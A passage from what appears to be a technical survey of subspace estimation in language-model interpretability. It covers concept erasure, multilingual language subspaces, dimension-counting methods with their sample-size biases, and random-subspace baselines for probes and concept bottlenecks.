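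Random subspaces of about equal size retained 57.9% accuracy for phones but only 7.5% for speakers, where guessing would give 7.8% and 2.7%. An estimated subspace that retained 60% would therefore be barely better than random for phones but far better for speakers. Random subspaces can do well when information is spread over many directions, and training can change how far it spreads. After BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions, random profession subspaces retained 84.1%, the same as the full activation.

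To find out why the speaker subspace did so badly, the researchers first estimated it from the same speakers that they used to train the probes. All four measures became nearly optimal, which suggests that the original subspace had fitted the peculiarities of its 40 speakers. They then estimated it from 1,172 other speakers and varied its dimension, out of a total of 768:

| Dimension | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
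|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 73.5% | 13.2% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

Containment improves steadily as the subspace grows, but purity falls sharply. At 500 dimensions, little speaker information remains outside the subspace, but a probe inside it can identify about 70% of phones. Some of both trends must come from size alone, since any subspace that takes up two thirds of the space will contain a lot of every kind of information. The sweep has no random subspaces of matching size, so we can't tell how much. The sweep does rule out a compact speaker subspace, at least one that LEACE can find from 1,172 voices.

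### The language subspace and multilingual reasoning

Researchers have also used an estimated subspace to try to improve a model. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, hypothesised that language-specific parts of the activations interfere with reasoning. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of eleven languages and used the SVD to separate what the averages share from the directions in which they differ. When they ran the model on a problem, they subtracted part of each middle-layer activation's projection onto these directions. In the upper layers, they put language information back so that the model would still answer in the language of the question.

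They tested ten models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in eleven languages. Average accuracy rose in all ten, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, and fidelity, the share of answers in the language of the question, rose from 79.75% to 84.44%. Fidelity fell in only one model, by 0.14 points. Gains on a test of commonsense reasoning were often larger. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 68.13% to 74.00%. They also reported that stronger removal raised accuracy further but made models more likely to answer in English.

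That drift towards English is good evidence that the subspace carries language information. It doesn't show that the subspace contains all of that information, or that removing language information caused the answers to improve. Punglia and colleagues tested these claims separately on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the SVD of language means, as in the original method, and their own PCA of the differences between translations of the same problem.

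They first measured how much of the difference between two translations each subspace captures. With ten dimensions, the subspaces captured the least between about half and two thirds of the way through each network, and more towards the output. At those low points, on MGSM, the mean-based subspace captured 24.0 to 44.8% of the variation and the subspace from PCA of differences captured 29.6 to 46.2%, so each left more than half of it outside.

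These numbers are far above the random baseline, since ten random directions captured about 0.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. But high capture is weak evidence that a subspace is specific to language, because PCA of the raw activations, which uses no labels, captured more than the mean-based subspace in two of the four models.

Next they removed each subspace and tested whether a frozen probe and a retrained probe could still identify the language. They trained the frozen probe on the original activations and tested it on the edited ones. They trained and tested the retrained probe on edited activations. The table shows the accuracy of frozen probes after ten directions were removed at one middle layer of each model. Guessing would give about 9%.

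| Model | Language means | PCA of differences | PCA without labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

In three of the models the frozen probe collapses, but the language information has not been erased. A retrained probe's accuracy never fell below 99.7% at any layer or strength, even after removing 100 directions. The retrained probe is the one that measures leakage, because a frozen probe tests only whether one particular classifier relied on the removed directions. The disruption of frozen probes also isn't specific to the language subspaces, since removing principal components computed without labels disrupted them about as much.

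The retrained probes did better than guessing, which is consistent with the LEACE theorem because Punglia and colleagues estimated the mean-based subspace from competition problems but trained and tested the probes on grade-school problems. The ten mean-based directions span all the differences between the eleven language means on the competition problems, so removing them makes those means equal and should reduce a linear probe to guessing on those problems. On the grade-school problems, the language means must still differ in other directions. The mean-based subspace therefore failed to transfer to new data, much as the speaker subspace did. Ten directions estimated from grade-school problems might have removed much more.

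The final experiment edited the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered MGSM questions, in 37 configurations. An answer counted as a joint success only if it was correct and in the language of the question.

| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten mean-based directions, half dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One mean-based direction, full dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

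The edit with the highest accuracy produced fewer useful answers than no edit, because the model switched languages so often. Only three of the 37 configurations improved joint success. The best of the three was the smallest edit, a single direction, but it was selected on the test problems.

Switching languages could also raise accuracy without the activation edit. A control experiment tested this by leaving the activations alone and replacing the worked examples and answer cue in the prompt with English or Chinese ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the other nine languages rose by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 with Chinese, while fidelity fell by 65 and 95 points. Models may be better at maths in these languages. English examples don't have to cause a switch, though. When GLM-Z1-9B was given English examples and told to answer in the language of the question, accuracy rose from 70.76%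 to 74.62% and fidelity from 94.53% to 97.02%.

None of this refutes the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported, as Punglia and colleagues acknowledge. The two protocols differ too much. Even without edits, Qwen2.5-7B had 69.82% accuracy and 79.75% fidelity in Zhao and colleagues' study, against 62.80% and 99.82% in Punglia and colleagues'. Punglia and colleagues cut answers off after 512 tokens, which truncated 79% of the unedited Telugu answers. They also applied each edit configuration to every language, while Zhao and colleagues tuned the edit strength for each language.

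The first study's released code chooses those strengths using a score that weights accuracy twice as heavily as fidelity, though it is unclear whether the published numbers came from that version of the code. If the strengths were chosen on the test problems, some of the gain would be selection bias. Because the first study reports accuracy and fidelity as separate averages, we also don't know how many answers were both correct and in the right language.

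### What redundancy means for where a concept is stored

In the simplest kind of redundancy, an activation contains the same label twice. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of an activation (y, y) and a probe that uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate ruins the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate just as well. Jiang found the same pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones. In one of them, probe accuracy was 0.987 before removing the probe's direction and 0.988 after removing it and fitting a new probe.

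One might try to measure redundancy by removing one probe direction after another until no new probe beats chance. Jiang did this in layers with 128 dimensions, removing at most 100 directions. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, at least some runs reached that limit.

But the count depends as much on the method as on the model. In the (y, y) example, the class means differ along (1, 1), and removing that one direction erases both copies. Belrose and colleagues found the same contrast when they erased part-of-speech information from BERT. Twenty rounds of removing probe directions took out 360 dimensions and still left a probe above chance, while LEACE took out 17. So a concept can survive the removal of hundreds of directions without occupying hundreds of dimensions.

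High retention therefore supports only the conclusion that the information is available in this subspace. Claiming that the concept is stored there and nowhere else also requires low leakage, measured with retrained probes on new data. Without low leakage, conclusions about the subspace's geometry are shaky too. Naowarat and colleagues note that researchers have described how concepts are arranged relative to each other using subspaces chosen for retention alone, and another subspace with equal retention might show a different arrangement.

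Steering has a similar problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output because some directions don't affect later layers. For five traits, such as formality, they compared steering with the mean difference and with the first principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across traits, yet the resulting texts scored about the same on each trait. The argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to, because any two vectors would give similar scores if neither had much effect.

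## Choosing the number of dimensions

After computing the SVD, researchers have to decide how many singular vectors, k, to keep. This choice affects almost every later result, because a larger subspace captures more of any vector, overlaps more with other subspaces by chance and does more damage when removed. Researchers also report k as a finding, for example that one concept has more dimensions than another. That is a much stronger claim than that k directions were enough for some purpose, because the count also depends on the number of examples, the number of classes and the noise.

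### Limits set by the data

The centred means of C classes add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. For the same reason, N centred examples span at most N − 1. N is usually much smaller than d, so this limit caps every estimate of dimension based on the spectrum, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out for language-model activations.

A subspace built from the means of eleven languages therefore has at most ten dimensions. One built from 28 professions has at most 27, and one built from two genders has one. These limits depend only on the number of classes, so they are not evidence that a model represents profession in more dimensions than gender.

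The limit of ten directions came from the mean-based method, not from the model. The PCA of translation differences by Punglia and colleagues doesn't have this limit, and it found many more directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first ten captured an average of 4.8% each of the squared length of new differences. The next ninety averaged only 0.29% each, but that is still ten times the 0.028% that a random direction captured.

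Using fewer prompts than the model has dimensions can also guarantee a conclusion in advance. To support their argument that many steering vectors are equivalent, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts, counted the singular values above 0.01, and called the remaining directions a null space with no effect on the output. They counted 57 to 63 singular values above this threshold in a Llama model with d = 4,096. But 200 centred activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would have put at least 95% of the space in the null space for any model with d = 4,096. Moving an activation along a direction could also change the output even if the activations for those 200 prompts didn't vary along it.

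Even when vectors span as many dimensions as their number allows, some of those dimensions may be only noise. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, such as "jester" and "editor", and averaged the activations over each role's responses. The 275 averages span 274 dimensions after centring. But each average comes from a limited number of responses, so it contains noise that differs from role to role. Because of this noise, the averages would span 274 dimensions even if the roles really differed along only five.

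The noise also varies between roles, because each role had up to 1,200 responses but Lu and colleagues kept roles with as few as ten suitable ones. If responses are independent, an average of ten has 120 times the noise variance of an average of 1,200. Replacing an activation's whole 274-dimensional component to swap one persona for another would therefore also change things unrelated to persona. Rather than use the full span, Lu and colleagues made separate vectors for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and found that 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of their variance.

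### Counting dimensions from the spectrum

The simplest rule is to fix a small k in advance, as He and colleagues did when they kept eight directions in their work on tool calls. This prevents tuning k on the results, but it assumes that the directions left out don't matter.

A variance threshold keeps the fewest directions that together account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 70% or 90%. Tang and colleagues applied a 98% threshold to the cross-covariance and got 68 to 73 dimensions for in-context learning. This method relies on noise making up little of the total. If noise is spread over hundreds of directions, reaching the threshold requires including many of them, so noisier data appear to have more dimensions.

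Papers also differ in whether they sum the singular values or their squares. Variance is proportional to the squares, but *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) applies its "energy" threshold to the unsquared values, which gives small singular values more weight than squaring would.

The elbow rule, or scree test, plots the singular values in descending order and cuts where a steep drop turns into a slow decline. It assumes a visible gap, and two people looking at the same plot may disagree about where it is.

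Other measures replace the cutoff with a soft count, which need not be a whole number. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals m when m directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, has the same property but uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. In the version that *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies to activations, each singular value is divided by their sum to give a share pᵢ, and

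effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that effective rank is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small variances. The difference can be very large. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each:

| Method | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Elbow | 1 |
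| 50% of the variance | 1 |
| 70% of the variance | 41 |
| 90% of the variance | 81 |
| 70% of the summed singular values | 68 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, from squared singular values | 20 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 89 |

None of these answers is wrong. They describe different features of the spectrum, so a dimension count means little without the method behind it.

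Estimates for real models also depend on the method. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports 158 dimensions for the text-embedding model BGE-large by the participation ratio, but 10.6 by the Levina–Bickel estimator, which measures how many directions the data vary along within a small neighbourhood. The cutoff below which a value counts as zero matters too. In *GRADE* (2026), which uses the rank of gradients to detect gaps in a model's knowledge, lowering the cutoff from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised the rank from 269 to 299.

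### Separating signal from noise

A more principled approach is to keep only the directions that are stronger than noise would produce. This is harder than it sounds, because noise produces strong directions too. Take N examples of pure isotropic noise in d dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The true spectrum is flat, but the SVD looks for the directions in which this particular sample varies most, and with few examples it finds some that vary a lot. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, the largest sample variance is close to

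(1 + √(d/N))².

For d = 2,560 and N = 300, this upper edge is about 15.4. The other nonzero variances go down to about 3.7, and the remaining 2,261 are exactly zero. Every direction has the same true variance, but the sorted variances appear to show structure, with a strongest direction and a gradual decline. With 3,000 examples, the upper edge falls to 3.7.

A real direction stands out above this edge only if its signal variance is more than about √(d/N) times the noise variance. That factor is 2.9 for 300 examples and 0.92 for 3,000, so a researcher who collects more data will often find more dimensions in the same model.

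Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, estimates the noise level by simulation. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe a popular version that shuffles the data instead:

1. Centre the data and compute the singular values.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every coordinate keeps its variance but loses its correlations with the others.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat with new shuffles, 19 times by default.
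4. Keep the first direction if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of every shuffled matrix. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

With 19 shuffles, pure noise passes the first test one time in twenty.

Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that in certain models the permutation method reliably finds large components but misses smaller ones. Shuffling spreads out a strong component's variance instead of removing it, which raises the apparent noise level and hides weaker components. This effect is called shadowing. To counter it, Dobriban and Owen subtract each component they find before testing the next. They also replace the shuffles with a calculated Marchenko–Pastur edge, which is faster and gives the same answer every time. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under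 Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) finds that these newer versions are still sensitive to large signals.

Activations add further problems. If one huge coordinate varies independently of the others, the first singular value is about the same before and after shuffling, and the procedure can stop at zero dimensions. Shuffling also leaves each column's mean unchanged, so the test can't detect the mean shift in an uncentred matrix of paired differences. Finally, the test only detects correlations between coordinates. Topic, sentence length and syntax all produce such correlations, so passing the test doesn't show that a direction is related to the concept.

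Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, start from a different goal. They assume that the data consist of a low-rank matrix plus white noise, meaning independent noise with the same standard deviation σ in every entry, and look for the cutoff that recovers the low-rank matrix with the least squared error. For an n × n matrix, the best cutoff is (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.309√n σ. If σ is unknown, one can use 2.858 times the median singular value instead. For N examples in a larger number of dimensions d, with β = N/d, the cutoff is λ(β)√d σ, where

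λ(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For N = 300 and d = 2,560, λ is about 1.60, so a direction is kept only if its variance is at least 22 times the noise variance. The noise edge is at 15.4 times. Directions between these two values are probably real, but the SVD estimates them so poorly that including them increases the total error. For the same reason, knowing the true rank r helps less than one might expect. In large square matrices, the worst-case error is 5nrσ² when one keeps exactly r directions, compared with 3nrσ² with this cutoff.

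Gradually shrinking the singular values does better still, with a worst case of 2nrσ². This supports using soft methods such as conceptors, which give each direction a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. The user still has to choose how much variance a direction needs to get a high weight.

The white-noise assumption fits activations poorly. In a study of negation, the "noise" is mostly real variation in topic and wording, and it is much larger in some directions than in others. The median singular value is therefore small compared with the largest ones, so the rule will probably keep many directions that have nothing to do with negation.

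### Using held-out data

One can choose k without making assumptions about the noise by checking which directions help on new examples. Measuring how much of each new activation the subspace captures doesn't work, because adding a direction never lowers that amount, so the best k would always be d.

In *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1 provides separation and interaction*, Dixon, Merrick and colleagues (2021) used prediction error to choose the number of dimensions for recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. They left out one trial and fitted a PCA to the others. In the left-out trial, they hid one neuron, estimated the component scores from the remaining neurons, and used those scores to predict the hidden neuron's activity. They repeated this for every trial and every neuron, then chose the number of components with the smallest total squared error. Adding components that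 fit noise increases this error. The method gave about three to five dimensions, and they used four. They decided against keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance because that could include noisy ones.

For a language model, prompts would replace trials and coordinates would replace neurons. The method still assumes that noise is independent across coordinates, since shared noise would improve prediction. Dixon and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative. Other studies of the same brain areas, with different methods and tasks, had found 4 to 16 dimensions.

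In held-out decoding, one trains a probe to predict the labels from subspaces of increasing size and stops when its accuracy on new data levels off. This works when the accuracy does level off, but for the speaker subspace in HuBERT it was still rising slightly at 700 of 768 dimensions. The stopping point also depends on how much training data the probe has.

If the subspace has a practical purpose, one can choose the k that performs best. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) removes language directions from text embeddings to make them more useful across languages. With LLaMA-2-7B, benchmark scores rose until about 14 directions had been removed and then gradually declined. Fourteen is therefore a good setting for this task, but later directions may well contain language information too, even though removing them does more harm than good.

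*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) trains a subspace for each k instead of using the SVD's ordering. It trains each subspace to preserve the model's output when an average replaces everything outside the subspace, then measures performance on held-out examples of a task. This finds small subspaces that can support the task, but the unmodified model may not rely on them.

### Why small samples look low-dimensional

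The participation ratio doesn't need a cutoff, but it depends heavily on sample size because its formula includes each example paired with itself. For N centred activations, the sum of the variances is the average squared length, and the sum of the squared variances is the average squared dot product over all N² pairs of examples, including these self-pairs.

For isotropic noise with variance 1, the squared length is about d. The squared dot product of two different examples averages d, but that of an example with itself is about d². Since 1 in N of the pairs is a self-pair, we get

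PR ≈ d² / (d + d²/N) = dN / (d + N).

With d = 2,560, the true participation ratio is 2,560, but the measured values are:

| Examples | Measured participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 300 | 269 |
| 3,000 | 1,381 |
| 30,000 | 2,359 |

Even with more examples than dimensions, the estimate can be little more than half the true value.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general version. When one can record every coordinate, as in a language model, it becomes

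1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true.

The approximation assumes that the examples have similar lengths and that N and the true value are both large. It implies that the estimate is close to the true value when the true value is low, but far below it when the true value is high. With 300 examples, a true value of 20 is estimated as 19, and a true value of 2,000 as 261.

Their correction leaves out the self-pairs and averages only over products of different examples, with similar adjustments for centring. It needs at least four examples, and a small bias remains because the result is a ratio of two estimates. They tested it on a Llama 3 base model with 4,096 coordinates, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the standard participation ratio was much too low at every layer, while the corrected one hardly depended on the number of sentences. The correction relies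 on averages of products, so it can't be applied directly to the effective rank.

Noise in the activations instead makes the data look higher-dimensional, because it adds variance in many directions. Chun and colleagues remove this effect by measuring each example twice and multiplying values only across the two measurements, so that independent noise averages out. A language model produces the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt (apart from rounding), so the second measurement would have to come from a paraphrase or another prompt with the same content. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) similarly computes participation ratios from two separate halves of its data.

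### Comparing dimension counts

These biases can reverse a comparison. Suppose concept A has a true participation ratio of 200 and concept B has one of 100. With 100 examples of A and 300 of B, the measured values are about 67 for A and 75 for B, so B appears to have more dimensions. A fair comparison needs the same number of examples, normalisation and threshold for both concepts. If it uses class means, it also needs the same number of classes, with the same number of examples in each. Even with matched sample sizes, more varied wording in one dataset will look like extra dimensions of the concept.

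An advantage of comparing layers is that the examples are usually the same. In the Llama 3 test, the standard participation ratio followed roughly the right pattern across layers even when its values were too low. But it can understate the size of a change. With 100 examples, a fall in the true value from 1,000 to 500 would appear as a fall from 91 to 83.

A single coordinate with very large variance can also make the estimated dimension fall. A thousand directions with a variance of 1 have a participation ratio of 1,000, and adding one direction with a variance of 10,000 lowers it to about 1.2. Very large activation values tend to appear in the middle layers, so anyone who reports that dimension falls with depth should check whether it still falls without the largest coordinates.

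Dividing the number of dimensions by the model's width, d, can reverse a comparison between models of different widths. *When Less is More* (2026) measured the effective rank of the vectors that models produce when they compress a text. It rose from 1,033 in Qwen3-1.7B to 1,169 in Qwen3-32B, but as a share of d it fell from 50% to 23%. Using a fixed number of vectors could also make the effective rank level off like this, so it would be worth checking whether it grows with more text.

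Small differences in effective rank should be reported with an interval. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that, at the layer where the models compress their input most, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3 to 10.6%) and the MLP block lowered it by 6.6% (1.7 to 12.9%). Both intervals exclude zero, so the direction of each change is fairly certain, but they are too wide to pin down its size.

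Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the result each time. Each draw should take a whole example, including all its tokens, translations and paraphrases. Fifty tokens from each of 100 texts make 5,000 rows, but these contain much less information than 5,000 independent examples, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

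The ordinary bootstrap also fails for the participation ratio, because drawing with replacement creates duplicates, which act as additional self-pairs. For 300 examples of isotropic noise in 2,560 dimensions, the original estimate is 269, but the bootstrap values cluster around 142, so the interval wouldn't contain the estimate. Using the corrected estimator in every draw avoids this if it leaves out pairs of duplicates as well as self-pairs. When the aim is only to compare two concepts, one can instead repeatedly draw equally large subsets of both without replacement and measure how much the difference between their estimates varies.

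## What a random subspace captures by chance

A random subspace usually captures some of a vector's squared length, even though its directions are chosen without reference to the vector. If every orientation of a k-dimensional subspace is equally likely, the chance level is k/d, the average fraction of squared length that the subspace captures from any nonzero vector in d dimensions.

### The k/d rule

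The length of a vector's projection onto a subspace depends only on the vector's length and its orientation relative to the subspace. Randomizing the vector's direction therefore gives the same distribution of projected lengths as randomizing the subspace's orientation. Let the subspace be spanned by the first k of d coordinate axes, and let u be a vector of length 1 with a random direction. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/d. The squared length of the projection is the sum of the first k squares, so it averages k/d.

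This holds for every vector, so it also holds for the average over any set of vectors, however unevenly they are distributed. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested this in ten models, using the differences between activations for 20,000 random pairs of prompts in each. Although the differences strongly favoured some directions, random 128-dimensional subspaces captured 16.9% in GPT-2 Small, where k/d is 16.7%, and 2.51% in Qwen3-14B, where k/d is 2.50%.

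The language-subspace study by Punglia and colleagues gives another check. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has d = 3,584, they measured how much of new translation differences each subspace captured:

| Dimension k | k/d | Random subspace | PCA of translation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 47.9% |
| 20 | 0.56% | 0.56% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 2.79% | 2.76% | 74.0% |

The expected capture of a random subspace depends only on k and d, so the random column could have been filled in without running the model. Exceeding that value shows only that the vectors are concentrated more in some directions than others, which is true of practically any set of activations.

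For a single vector, the standard deviation of the capture across random subspaces is about √(2/k) times its mean, which is 14% of the mean for k = 100 and 71% for k = 4. Averaging over many vectors reduces this variation only if they point in different directions.

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps about √(k/d) of the distance between two class means, so 100 dimensions out of 3,584 keep 2.8% of the squared distance but 17% of the distance. Bell tested this in GPT-2 Small (d = 768) by measuring the distance from an activation to its nearest neighbour. Random subspaces of 32, 64, 128 and 256 dimensions kept 18.9%, 28.0%, 40.8% and 59.1% of that distance, compared with predictions of 20.4%, 28.9%, 40.8% and 57.7%.

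A subspace can matter to the model even if it captures no more than a random one would. Bell also tested the 128 directions along which small changes affected GPT-2 Small's loss most. They kept 39.4% of the nearest-neighbour distance, about the same as random directions. Yet in the GPT-2 models, keeping only these directions changed the next-token predictions just 50 to 60% as much as removing them did.

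### Why a small capture can be enough for decoding

Suppose two equally common classes have activations in d = 2,560 dimensions, and the activations in each class vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the means are a distance D apart, the best classifier's accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With D = 20 or D = 60, the accuracy is practically 100%.

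A random projection shrinks the distance between the means to about D√(k/d). But it doesn't shrink the noise along the directions it keeps, which still has a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy inside the subspace is therefore about Φ(½D√(k/d)):

| Distance between means | Dimension k | Distance inside the subspace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 2.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 20 | 24 | 1.9 | 83% |

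In the first row, the subspace captures only 0.16% of the squared distance between the means. Accuracy is still high because the original distance was far larger than the 3.3 standard deviations needed to reach 95%. Distances this large are also easy to miss in the overall variance. When the means are 20 standard deviations apart, the class accounts for less than 4% of the variance, because the noise adds up over 2,560 directions.

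The table's figures are for subspaces that capture exactly k/d, but random subspaces vary. In the first row, 90% of them would give accuracies between 69% and 97%, with an average of about 85%. A single draw is therefore a poor baseline, and Naowarat and colleagues averaged their results over five draws.

### Guessing level and random-subspace accuracy

Guessing gives 50% accuracy in every row of that table. Comparing a probe with guessing only tests whether its subspace contains any information about the label, so we also need to compare it with probes in random subspaces to test whether its subspace contains more than an arbitrary one would.

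Suppose a researcher estimates a 24-dimensional gender subspace in a model where the means are 20 apart, and a probe inside it reaches 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and a probe in a random 4-dimensional subspace would reach 65%, but one in a random 24-dimensional subspace would reach 83%. So the random baseline needs the same dimension as the estimated subspace.

Guessing among C equally common classes gives an accuracy of 1/C. Punglia and colleagues shuffled the labels for eleven languages and measured 8.6 to 9.3%, close to 1/11. Accuracy in a random subspace has no such formula, because it depends on how far apart the classes are. It can be far above guessing, as it was for phones in HuBERT.

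It is often easy for a probe to do better than guessing. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied arithmetic in three language models and found that probes could decode 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%). The subspaces for most pairs of concepts also aligned more closely than expected by chance, partly because related concepts depend on the same digits. The paper concludes that probe accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

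Random baselines are even weaker when the experiment removes a subspace instead of keeping it. Removing four random directions out of 2,560 shrinks a distance of 60 to 59.95, too small a change to affect any probe. This explains why removing even 100 random directions had no effect on the language probes of Punglia and colleagues.

### What correlated noise changes

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of normally distributed noise, the same in both classes, the accuracy of the best classifier becomes

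Φ(½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

To get the accuracy inside a subspace, one first projects both δ and Σ onto it. With isotropic noise this gives the earlier formula.

In the full space, a classifier can rely on low-noise directions, but each direction in a random subspace mixes all the original ones, so its noise variance is on average the mean variance over the whole space. Suppose 100 of the 2,560 directions have a noise variance of 78 instead of 1, and the class means, still 60 apart, differ only along the other 2,460. Accuracy in the full space is unaffected, but the mean noise variance rises to 4, and accuracy in a random 4-dimensional subspace falls from 88% to about 73%.

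A single very noisy direction does less harm because it adds noise along only one direction inside the subspace, so a classifier can ignore that direction and use the other three. Even if the noise is enormous, accuracy falls only to about 85%.

So accuracy in the full space doesn't determine accuracy in a random subspace, and a calculation that assumes isotropic noise can be far off. It is safer to measure the baseline by training a new probe in each random subspace.

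### Random dimensions in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one noun phrase. The phrase in the second sentence is more general than the one in the first, more specific, or unrelated. Whether the second sentence follows depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context, such as a negation, reverses the direction of the inference.

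One study took the final activation of several BERT and RoBERTa models, kept only a few randomly chosen directions, and passed the result to each model's own classifier. With as few as three random directions, accuracy sometimes matched that of the full activation and sometimes fell far below it. Accuracy fluctuated as more random directions were added, instead of rising steadily.

This test differs slightly from the decoding experiment in the previous example because the classifier was not retrained. A new probe can adapt to whatever a projection leaves, but a fixed classifier depends on whether the remaining directions happen to move its scores toward the correct label. Matching the full activation's accuracy also shows less when that accuracy was low to begin with. One RoBERTa model in the random-direction test started at about 80% accuracy, but the other started at only 57%.

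A single random draw could make almost any estimated subspace look good or bad by comparison. Rozanova and colleagues warn that an unusually lucky draw could lead researchers to dismiss a relevant feature.

Keeping the directions that probes chose for the correct answer, or for the two relevant features combined, raised accuracy faster and more consistently than keeping random directions. Keeping the directions for the context alone was not much better than keeping random ones. These comparisons are more informative than the final accuracy, since any method recovers the full activation once it keeps enough directions.

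Removing directions was much less informative. Removing a few random directions consistently had no effect, as the k/d rule predicts. But removing the probe directions for the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in one of the better models, though by 16.5 in another. The correct answer would have been nearly irrelevant to the first model under the earlier argument that a feature is irrelevant if removing it does no more harm than removing random directions.

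### Random concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which are mostly used to classify images, provide evidence on a larger scale. They score an image on a list of human-readable concepts, such as "has wings", then predict its class from the scores alone. Many compute each score as the dot product of the image's activation and a concept vector, so their final classifiers use only the activation's projection onto a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are concepts.

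In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) compared carefully chosen concepts with random phrases from a dictionary. They used activations from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same 512-dimensional space.

| Images | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Chosen concepts | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9–91.2% | 94.6% |
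| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 200 | 68.5% | 69.0–71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9–71.1% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

On the first three datasets, choosing relevant concepts gains less than 3 points. On the bird dataset it gains 13, even though 400 concepts could span most of the 512 dimensions. Random directions might have done better there than random dictionary phrases, since 400 random directions would keep 78% of the squared distances on average. The phrase vectors are not spread evenly over the space, and they probably lie mostly in directions that carry little information about birds. A random list of words is therefore not the same baseline as a random subspace.

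Wang and Paschke also built a version that classifies in several steps, each with its own set of concepts. On CIFAR-10 they divided the 60 concepts among four decision points, about 15 each. Accuracy with random phrases fell to 76.5%, while accuracy with chosen concepts stayed at 91.6%. The choice of concepts matters more when each decision uses fewer of them. *VLG-CBM* (2024) gives what it describes as the first formal analysis of random concept layers and proposes a related remedy, which is to take into account the number of concepts that each prediction effectively uses.

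Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random vectors instead of random phrases. On several image datasets, learned concept vectors only marginally outperformed the same number of random ones. As the number of random vectors grew, accuracy approached that of the full activation, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more precisely.

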